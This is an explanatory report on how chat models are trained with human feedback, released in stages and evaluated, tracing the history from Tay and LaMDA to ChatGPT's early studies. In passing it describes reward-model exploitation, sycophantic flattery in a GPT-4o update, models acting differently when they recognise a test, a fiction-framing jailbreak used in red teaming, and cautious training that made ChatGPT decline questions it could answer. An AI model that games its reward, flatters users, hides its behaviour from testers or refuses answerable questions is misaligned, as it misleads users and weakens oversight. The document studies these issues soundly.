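# How the public release of dialogue models shapes their evaluation

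## How a chat model is trained, released and tested

A dialogue model, or chat model, is a language model that its developer has trained further to hold a conversation with a user. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. Others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers keep changing chat models while people use them, which makes the models harder to evaluate. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about one faulty update, the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model on a particular date, and the public may be using a different version by the time a study is published.

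The clearest public account of how the training works is OpenAI's early 2022 description of InstructGPT, a group of models. OpenAI (2022) used the same methods to train ChatGPT but collected the data slightly differently.

### From web text to a chat model

The first stage is pretraining. The developer feeds a neural network an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the network's numerical weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, whereas a model with further training replies that the capital is Paris. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in the InstructGPT paper, *Training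 language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute this to a mismatch between the training objective of predicting the next word of a web page and the goal of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Supervised fine-tuning is the first remedy. People write good answers to example prompts, and the developer trains the network on them with the same next-token method as before. Only the answer's tokens count in this training, so the network learns to reply rather than to imitate users. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors wrote the answers. The training set had roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote some of them, and the rest came from customers of OpenAI's API, the programming interface through which developers send prompts to a model. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

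Writing model answers is slow work, and people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write a good one themselves. The next stage turns such judgements into a number. OpenAI's contractors saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. From rankings on 33,000 prompts the company trained a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. For every pair, training lowers the quantity

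$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\psi}(x,y_w)-r_{\psi}(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, $r_{\psi}$ the reward model's score ($\psi$ stands for its weights) and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores mean anything. A difference of 0 stands for a coin toss, a difference of 1 for a 73% chance that a contractor prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 for 88%.

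Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The model writes its own answers to a set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ r_{\psi}(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

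Here $\pi_{\theta}$ is the model in training, $\theta$ its weights, and $\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)$ the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from that collection and answers from the model. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from that copy. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the answers the model now gives, and is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. The developer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

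The penalty is needed because the reward model makes mistakes, and training on the score alone tends to exploit them. Suppose the reward model overrates padded answers by one point. If training solved the objective exactly, it would multiply the starting odds of a padded answer over an equally good plain one by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The same small error would make padding modestly more common at the first value and nearly universal at the second. Something similar happened with ChatGPT, whose wordiness OpenAI attributed partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

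RLHF trains a model to maximise the reward model's score, which is a rough proxy for the quality of its answers. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The criteria also differed between training and evaluation. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because those were what the researchers cared about most.

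Training recipes have since grown more complicated. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it combined reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and user approval, and that their relative weights shape the result. Lambert describes a newer stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Lambert also describes some 2026 recipes in which a developer trains several specialist models and then uses them all as teachers for a final one. The leading developers do not publish the full details, so outsiders mostly have to infer what a model was trained to do from how it behaves.

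### What "the model" refers to

A name such as Claude or GPT-6 can refer to a set of weights, an endpoint or a product, and findings about one may not hold for the others.

The weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay fixed until someone trains the network again. An endpoint is a named address in an API. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 9 November 2026 list *claude-fable-5-2* as the name developers can use to reach Claude Fable 5.2. The product is the website or app that the public uses. It combines the weights with a system prompt (instructions the developer places before the user's first message), filters that block or redirect some requests, a memory of earlier chats, and settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers.

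The system prompts and filters added to a model can considerably affect its test results. Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, which Anthropic revises periodically. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that these revisions do not apply to the API, so a researcher who sends questions through the API is testing Claude without instructions that every app user gets. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The two had identical weights, but Fable 5 had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Where those safeguards stayed inactive, the two models scored about the same. Where they triggered, Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5's level of alignment would be similar,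 since the underlying model was the same. This inference is sound for the weights but weaker for what Fable 5 users will see, because the safeguards can change the responses.

Sometimes nobody outside the company can see the wrapping around a model's weights. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 launched with a restriction that deliberately weakened its help with prompts about building highly capable AI, without notifying users. Anthropic has since modified the restriction. An outside tester who measured those skills in the first days would have had no reason to suspect that anything but the weights caused the low score.

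Product names add a further difficulty because one name can cover several models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that when GPT-6 came to ChatGPT's Chat tab in October 2026, subscribers to the main paid plans got GPT-6 Sol, free users got GPT-6 Luna, and the "Pro" reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra. A model's settings can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning at some settings, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also shortened the time at the "Extended" setting by accident, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it until the company corrected the mistake on 4 February.

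An API endpoint is more stable to study than a chat app, but it can still change. In May 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API at the same time. The app can also change without the API. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the API as it was, so researchers could keep testing a model that the public could no longer chat with.

### Previews, staged rollouts and silent updates

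"Release" covers several arrangements. In a preview, the developer gives access before it considers the product finished, or without committing to a general launch. ChatGPT began as a free "research preview" open to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. It decided not to make the model generally available because of its large jump in capability, and planned to apply what it learned to the release of later models.

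In a staged rollout, a developer releases a model to different groups at different times. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to select organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. The developer can stop the rollout if something goes wrong early on, but until it finishes, two people who both say they use the latest ChatGPT may be using different models.

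In a silent update, a developer changes a chat model but keeps its name, and either doesn't announce the change or publishes a note with too little detail to show what changed. The entry for 25 April 2025 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* listed improvements in when GPT-4o saves memories and in how it solves science and maths problems. The same update made the model noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI later conceded that it had not proactively announced the change and had said too little in its notes.

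The launch of GPT-6.2 in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to say when a model came out. Some early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks. An OpenAI employee replied that he believed some reviewers had missed substantial changes the company made in the last three to four days before launch (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If he is right, part of the early criticism describes a version that the public never received. On 17 November GPT-6.2 arrived in Work and Codex, ChatGPT's tools for longer projects and for programming, while ordinary Chat kept its existing models. A week later Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reported that Chat was getting a specially tuned version of GPT-6.2 Sol.

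### Kinds of test

The most familiar kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. It is a form of offline evaluation, which involves no live users. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the base model it came from. The marking rule can matter as much as the questions. For o3-pro, OpenAI counted a question as solved only if the model got it right in four attempts out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each attempt would pass about 66% of the time under that rule. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they contain only what somebody thought to include. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, the main tasks in public datasets, made up about 18% of what API customers asked for, against about 57% for open-ended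 writing and brainstorming. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Human ratings suit open-ended tasks better. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, or grade one answer on a scale (1 to 7 in the InstructGPT project). OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers added a few worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71%, so some of the gap came from how GPT-3 had been prompted. The raters had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted.

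In an expert spot check, experienced staff talk to a new model for hours, without fixed questions, and judge how it comes across. OpenAI informally calls these "vibe checks". Before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, some of these testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Such impressions are hard to weigh against good test scores, and OpenAI launched the update despite them.

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. If it refuses to explain how to make a poison, a tester might ask again, presenting the request as a scene in a novel. A success proves that the failure is possible but gives little idea of how often ordinary users will run into it, since most of them aren't trying to make the model misbehave. Developers usually report red teaming and other safety tests in a system card, a public document on a model's testing and known risks.

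In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version of the model to a small, randomly chosen group of real users, leaves everyone else on the old one and compares their reactions. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Suppose 62% of ratings are positive for the new version and 60% for the old. With enough users, that is good evidence that people like the new version slightly more, but it doesn't show whether its answers are more accurate. An A/B test is also a limited release, because the people in the trial group are already using the new version.

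Monitoring begins once a version is in general use. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of responses, but automated tools detected a rise in content flags.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through most of these checks. The offline evaluations generally looked good and the A/B test users seemed to like it, yet within two days of the full rollout OpenAI concluded that the model's behaviour was not acceptable, and it began withdrawing the update the next day. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It could have written one, since its staff had already discussed the risk. But OpenAI also said in its post about the update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than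 a year earlier, and a company cannot easily test for a use that has yet to develop. Release therefore reveals some problems that the company could have tested for beforehand and others that appear only when large numbers of people use the model over time. The share of each is an empirical question, and it underlies the history that follows.

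## From laboratory ratings to ChatGPT: how developers described their targets, 2016 to 2022

Between 2016 and 2022, the developers of open-domain chatbots, which are meant to talk about any topic, had no agreed measure of success. Some asked people to judge the chatbot just after using it, while others paid crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, to grade individual replies. These methods reward different behaviour. OpenAI instead trained ChatGPT on rankings of alternative replies to the same message.

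### Live users as judges

On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit unveiled Tay, an experimental chatbot. By Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", according to *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016). Tay's brief time in public had exposed a serious fault, but an incident like this doesn't produce a score comparable with another chatbot's.

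In September 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million competition in which university teams built "socialbots" for its voice assistant, Alexa. The goal was a coherent and engaging conversation lasting 20 minutes. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) describes the first year. From 8 May 2017, Alexa users could say "Alexa, let's chat" and be connected to one of 15 socialbots without being told which. They could stop at any time, and Amazon then asked them to rate from 1 to 5 stars how they felt "about speaking with this socialbot again", a wording recorded in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). By early November users had spent more than 40,000 hours talking to the socialbots, and their ratings had helped to choose the finalists.

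Users rated conversations they had held themselves, which is an advantage over hiring a stranger to read the transcript. But they rated whether they wanted to come back, so a socialbot could earn five stars for cheerful gossip even if half of it was wrong. Amazon therefore had trained analysts label some of the exchanges for correctness, coherence and interest. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) describes a larger effort, in which annotators graded about 15,000 conversations on five metrics, including whether replies stayed on topic.

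It is still somewhat unclear what the star ratings measured. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) reports that the number of turns in a conversation had correlated with users' ratings at least as well as any other metric that can be computed without a trained model. People presumably talk longer with a socialbot they like, so the correlation doesn't prove that longer conversations raise ratings.

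The way Amazon divided traffic among the socialbots also affected what an average rating meant. In the early months it sent more users to the higher-rated socialbots to give people a better experience. If one socialbot averages 4 stars and another 2, equal traffic produces an overall average of 3. Sending two thirds of users to the better one raises that average to about 3.3, although neither socialbot has improved. For the semi-finals Amazon gave every socialbot equal traffic, which made the comparison fairer.

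### Laboratory definitions of a good reply

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Crowdworkers graded its replies one at a time. They first judged whether a reply made sense in context, and were to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If it made sense, they also judged whether it was specific. For example, "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer would count as specific.

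The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the mean of the two percentages:

$$\text{SSA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sensible replies}}{\text{all replies}} + \frac{\text{specific replies}}{\text{all replies}}\right)$$

Suppose workers grade ten replies, find eight sensible, and find five of those eight specific. Sensibleness is 80%, specificity is 50%, and the SSA, their average, is 65%. Because only sensible replies can count as specific, the SSA effectively gives one point for a sensible and specific reply, half a point for a sensible but generic one, and none for one that is not sensible.

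To show why specificity matters, the researchers wrote GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

In free conversations of 14 to 28 turns, the full version of Meena scored an SSA of 79%. Two well-known older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, each scored 56%. People talking to one another scored 86%. They lost points mostly for being unspecific, since 97% of their messages were sensible but only 75% were specific.

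Google did not train Meena on any of these ratings. Training minimised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the test text and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each actual token $w_i$, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Meena's best version reached 10.2. When Adiwardana and colleagues compared versions of the model, differences in perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA in free conversation ($R^2 = 0.93$). This surprised them, since earlier automatic metrics had matched human judgement poorly. It also suggested that developers could make models better at conversation simply by improving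 next-token prediction.

The correlation between perplexity and SSA is a weaker result than it looks, because every version compared was a Meena model trained on the same data. Perplexity also did not explain Meena's last improvement. The researchers raised its SSA from 72% to 79% without retraining the network, by changing how it chose among possible replies and by blocking replies that repeated earlier ones. Before that fix, about a third of free conversations contained repetition towards the end. In one, Meena kept saying it would love to go to Japan while the user accused it of lying. This fault had little chance to appear in the fixed test set, where contexts were at most three turns long.

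The comparison between Meena and XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, shows how much a score depends on what developers were aiming for. XiaoIce got an SSA of only 31%, though volunteers said its replies showed empathy and personality. Its developers had reportedly optimised it for long-term engagement, and Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that this arguably gave Meena an advantage. After writing the paper, they learned from the XiaoIce team that the site they had used was running a limited version.

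Two years later, Google researchers found that sensibleness and specificity no longer separated adequate replies from good ones. For example, if someone asks how to throw a ball, telling them to pick it up and then throw it is both sensible and specific. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) therefore added interestingness, which a reply earned if it was likely to catch someone's attention or was unexpected, witty or insightful. The researchers measured the quality of LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, by averaging the percentages of replies that met each of the three criteria.

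They measured safety separately, against a long list of rules on matters such as medical advice, stereotypes and misinformation. A reply passed if, for every rule, at least two of three raters saw no violation. The test conversations came from people who tried to provoke bad replies.

Groundedness is the percentage of replies making claims about the outside world whose claims are supported by authoritative sources. If a chatbot gives 100 replies, 40 make such claims and sources support 30 of those, its groundedness is 75%. A chatbot could score 100% by making a single supported claim and otherwise chatting, so the researchers also reported informativeness, the percentage of all replies that make supported claims, which is 30% in this example.

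| Measure (%) | Pretrained only, 137 billion parameters | LaMDA, 2 billion | LaMDA, 137 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2 | 81.8 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 49.8 | 74.8 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 15.8 | 23.4 | 25.7 |
| Quality (mean of the three above) | 48.6 | 60.0 | 65.7 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 57.9 | 53.0 | 73.2 |
| Informativeness | 41.3 | 41.8 | 62.3 |

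The smallest LaMDA was safer than a pretrained model nearly 70 times its size, so increasing size alone was a poor way to improve safety. Improving groundedness required both a larger model and further training, which included teaching the model to consult a search system before answering.

Unlike Meena, LaMDA learned from the ratings. It wrote several candidate replies, predicted how raters would grade each one, discarded any that fell below a safety threshold and ranked the rest by

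$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Google's evaluation criteria thus also helped determine which reply LaMDA gave. High scores on those criteria show that the method worked, but they are weaker evidence about qualities the raters were not asked to judge. For instance, when crowdworkers used LaMDA as a music recommender, they found only 57% of its replies helpful. About 9% recommended no music, and about 7% had a broken link.

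Thoppilan and colleagues distinguished interesting replies from replies that keep the user talking, and aimed only for the former. The Alexa Prize, by contrast, had set a 20-minute conversation as its target. They acknowledged that their safety score missed slow harms, such as a user becoming dependent on the system, and that most of their adversarial testers found common problems but not rare ones. Longer use by more people might reveal both the slow harms and the rare problems.

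### Meta's case for a public test

In August 2022 Meta put its BlenderBot 3 chatbot on a website open to adults in the United States. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued for doing so because crowdworkers are expensive and follow instructions about what to discuss, which may not reflect what real users want. They also argued that harms in deployment are often unexpected, so conversations with real people may be the best safety test available. With users' consent, they planned to release the conversations without identifying details and train later versions on them.

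Each message came with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons. Users liked 4.0% of 9,197 messages from the largest model and disliked about 3%. They didn't react to the other 93%, and may have been satisfied, bored or unaware of the buttons. In one laboratory test, crowdworkers had to judge every reply and called 64.8% of them good, but the live ratings can't be compared with that figure because users rated so few messages. The counts of rare problems were also tiny. Users flagged about 15 of the large model's messages (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate.

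To check whether the public's ratings could be trusted, Shuster and colleagues showed crowdworkers a sample of the smaller model's messages that users had rated. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. A message counted as disliked if even one of three workers objected, which helps explain the difference because it raised agreement with dislikes and lowered agreement with likes.

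The users behaved worse than the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages bad and 42% of those rude or inappropriate, which is about 13% of all human messages. Some users behaved this way repeatedly, and the researchers cited Tay as a warning of what hostile users can do. The crowdworkers found none of the smaller model's bad messages rude. The researchers tested the danger of hostile users on a separate benchmark, where a model trained only on data from well-meaning users had an error rate of 4%. The rate rose to 31% when half the users were trolls. Filtering that considered each user's record as well as the individual message brought it down to 12%.

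### What OpenAI said it was optimising

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT* (2022), was originally subtitled "Optimizing language models for dialogue". It describes how human trainers held conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It trained a reward model on the rankings and used that model's scores to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. This method is narrower than the subtitle, which suggests that OpenAI had some measure of good dialogue and trained the model to increase it.

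So trainers judged one message at a time. If a user needs six exchanges to fix a faulty program, a trainer ranking versions of the fourth reply can favour the one that seems most likely to lead to a fix, but the procedure OpenAI described does not score whether the program finally ran. The trainer is also paid to stand in for the user and has less at stake if the advice is wrong.

OpenAI hoped for a broader outcome than either the subtitle or the rankings covered. It wrote that the dialogue format let ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and reject inappropriate requests, and it supported this with a handful of sample conversations. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, the older InstructGPT answered as if he had, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. This example shows that ChatGPT can correct a false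 premise, but not how often it does. OpenAI's post had no table of ratings comparable to Google's.

ChatGPT's wordiness is the clearest case of training that rewarded behaviour its developers did not want. OpenAI attributed it to the trainers' preference for long answers and to over-optimisation, in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. OpenAI said the same causes led ChatGPT to overuse certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI.

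OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised training also misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the trainer knows. If a trainer writes down an obscure date from memory, a model that never learned that date is trained to state dates it doesn't know.

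ChatGPT also usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. It sometimes complied with harmful requests or showed bias, and OpenAI expected its content filter to miss some unsafe content and block some safe content. OpenAI also acknowledged that small changes in wording could decide whether the model answered correctly or claimed not to know. An evaluation that asked each question only once, in one form, would therefore be unreliable.

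The label spread more widely than these details. At launch, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* called ChatGPT "dialogue-optimized". In July 2023 Meta described Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of its Llama 2 models, as "optimized for dialogue use cases". Meta, too, had trained reward models on people's comparisons of replies. The phrase mainly distinguishes a chat model from a base model. Readers can't tell from it whose preferences the developer collected or what those people were told to prefer, and those instructions may have been quite different for two models with the same label.

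### Releasing in order to learn

OpenAI offered the free preview to get feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses. It asked in particular about problems it was "not already aware of" and harmful answers that users might get without trying to provoke them. Users could report bad answers in the interface and enter a contest for up to $500 in API credits. The idea for the contest came partly from bug bounties, which software companies pay to people who report security flaws.

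A contest tends to attract people who enjoy looking for faults, but the harms OpenAI most wanted to hear about happen to users who aren't looking for them. A user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it. BlenderBot 3's users had reacted to only about 7% of its messages, even though each message had a feedback button beside it. User reports, like red teaming, are a poor guide to how common a problem is.

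OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment", in which it puts a system into use, learns from what happens, and applies the lessons to the next one. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published that March, explained that OpenAI had learned much more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. People had often misused its API models in ways other than those it had feared most. OpenAI had also found limitations in existing evaluations and was building new benchmarks and classifiers in response. In June 2022, OpenAI and other providers set out shared principles in *Best practices for deploying language models*, which included publishing such lessons so that other companies could use them. OpenAI said its experience with GPT-3 and the programming model Codex shaped the safeguards in ChatGPT.

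This was a change from 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use. OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the change by contrasting two ways AI might develop. If highly capable AI arrived in a single jump, developers could only practice for it by treating present systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. If AI improves step by step, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

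The argument also assumes that mistakes in the current release are small enough to correct, and that the lessons will carry over to a more capable model that people may use differently. OpenAI's experience with misuse supports the claim that release reveals problems the company's researchers had not predicted. It doesn't establish that release is the only way to find those problems, or that the benefit outweighs the harm to the people who encounter them first.

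Other developers limited access to their models. The Decoder reported that DeepMind had decided for security reasons not to release Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback and able to look up information online. Google had published detailed ratings of LaMDA but was offering it only in a test environment, where few people could try it. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without any ratings and let anyone with an account test it.

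## The first evaluations of ChatGPT, December 2022 to late 2023

Outside researchers began publishing scores for ChatGPT within three weeks of its release. On 20 December, Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2022) posted *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, which reported ChatGPT's results on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, taken in three steps by medical students and new doctors. *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the Medical Licensing Exams?*, a second medical study, by Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2022), followed six days later. On 30 December, Bowen Zhang, Daijun Ding and Liwen Jing posted a paper on stance detection, the task of working out whether a text is for or against something. All three papers were preprints, posted online before peer review.

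Broader studies took longer. *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2023) and *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) both appeared on 8 February 2023, ten weeks after the release. The licensing exam study came out in a journal the next day.

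Before OpenAI opened an API for ChatGPT on 1 March 2023, almost everyone had to use the public website. Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, describe collecting answers about 860 tweets by hand, at no more than about 40 an hour. By the time they decided to add a second dataset, OpenAI had replaced the version they were testing. The API made much larger studies practical. In May, *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets* (2023) covered 140 tasks and 255,000 responses, whereas Qin and colleagues had tested about 19,400 items.

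The literature grew quickly. A review of three databases (PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science) counted 1,105 articles on ChatGPT or its underlying models from December 2022 to June 2023. Of the 518 with a recorded publication date, 4 appeared in December, 38 in February and 143 in May. The count fell to 98 in June, probably because the databases had not yet indexed all the new articles. Many of the articles did not test anything. Among those in Scopus and Web of Science, 44% were research articles and about 46% were letters, editorials or notes. Medicine accounted for 668 of the 935 articles with a recorded subject. This probably overstates medicine's lead, since PubMed is a medical database and the search excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work.

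### Single answers from a dialogue model

For the licensing exam study, Kung and colleagues took sample questions that the exam's organisers had released in June 2022 and removed those with images. They entered each remaining question in three ways: as an open-ended question, as the original multiple-choice question, and as multiple choice with a request to explain the reasoning. They started a new chat for each entry. Two physicians independently marked the answers as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled disagreements.

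The pass mark varies from year to year but is about 60%. Whether ChatGPT reached it depends heavily on how one scores the indeterminate answers. In each cell below, the first figure excludes them and the second counts them as incorrect.

| Question format | Step 1 (%) | Step 2CK (%) | Step 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 75.0 / 45.4 | 61.5 / 54.1 | 68.8 / 61.5 |
| Original multiple choice | 55.8 / 36.1 | 59.1 / 56.9 | 61.3 / 55.7 |
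| Multiple choice with explanation | 64.5 / 41.2 | 52.4 / 49.5 | 65.2 / 59.8 |

The gap between 75.0% and 45.4% on the open questions in Step 1 implies that about 39% of those answers were indeterminate. A student who doesn't settle on an answer gets no credit, so the second figures are the fairer comparison with a human candidate. Only one of those nine figures reaches 60%, and in the original exam format ChatGPT scores below 60% on every step.

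These figures come from the journal version of Kung and colleagues' paper. The preprint used 305 questions rather than about 350, and none of its stricter figures reached 60%. Even so, Kung and colleagues wrote in the preprint that ChatGPT was "comfortably within the passing range" and listed it as an author. In the journal version, they wrote that it "approaches the passing range" and removed it from the author list. The journal wording is closer to the evidence, but the stronger claim had already been public for seven weeks.

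Qin and colleagues compared ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on 20 datasets. They entered every test item through the ChatGPT website between 10 and 31 January 2023, clearing the conversation before each query. ChatGPT did better at arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it got 75.4% right when prompted to reason step by step, against 59.5% for GPT-3.5. On COPA, where the task is to pick the more likely of two causes or effects, ChatGPT got 58% right and GPT-3.5 got 93%.

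Some of the COPA failures look like a mismatch between the test and the product. One question asked for the effect of staying up late, and the options were vivid dreams and feeling tired in the morning. ChatGPT replied that both were possible and explained why. This answer received no marks, though it would be reasonable in conversation, where the person could then ask which was more likely.

ChatGPT also lost points for wordiness, which its training had rewarded because OpenAI's trainers preferred longer answers. Its summaries of chat messages averaged 43 words, while the reference summaries averaged 20 and GPT-3.5's averaged 23. On ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with the reference, ChatGPT scored 30.2 and GPT-3.5 scored 32.4. But length can't fully explain the lower score, because when Qin and colleagues asked for no more than 25 words, the summaries shrank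 to about 26 words on average and the score fell further, to 29.3.

Even the dialogue test, MuTual, was multiple choice. The model reads a conversation between two other people and picks the best next line from four. In one example, a girl asks her father for money for two $18 concert tickets, and the correct reply gives the total as $36. ChatGPT scored 78.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 75.2%. The difference is about 25 questions out of 886, which chance could account for, though Qin and colleagues called it a large margin. A model trained specifically for the task had already reached 93.5%.

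These studies measured how well ChatGPT handles one self-contained request. The results are useful to, say, a company that wants to sort thousands of customer reviews, but they are weak evidence about dialogue. Clearing the conversation kept earlier questions from influencing later answers, which is sensible in a benchmark. It also removed the follow-up questions and corrections that OpenAI had presented as the point of the dialogue format.

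Bang and colleagues came closer to testing a conversation. Most of their study used existing datasets, 21 in all, and found that ChatGPT averaged 64.33% across ten kinds of reasoning, so they called it an unreliable reasoner. But they also tried improving its answers over several turns. This raised its summarisation score by 8% on one version of ROUGE, and its translation score by 2% on a measure of overlap with a reference translation. We can't tell from this experiment whether ordinary users would know what to ask for in a second turn to get similar improvements.

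A few researchers did use conversation as the test. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of early assessments, includes a "dialectical" evaluation in which users could shift ChatGPT's stated beliefs by arguing with it, an effect that benchmarks scoring only the first answer could not have detected.

### How a test can contaminate the next one

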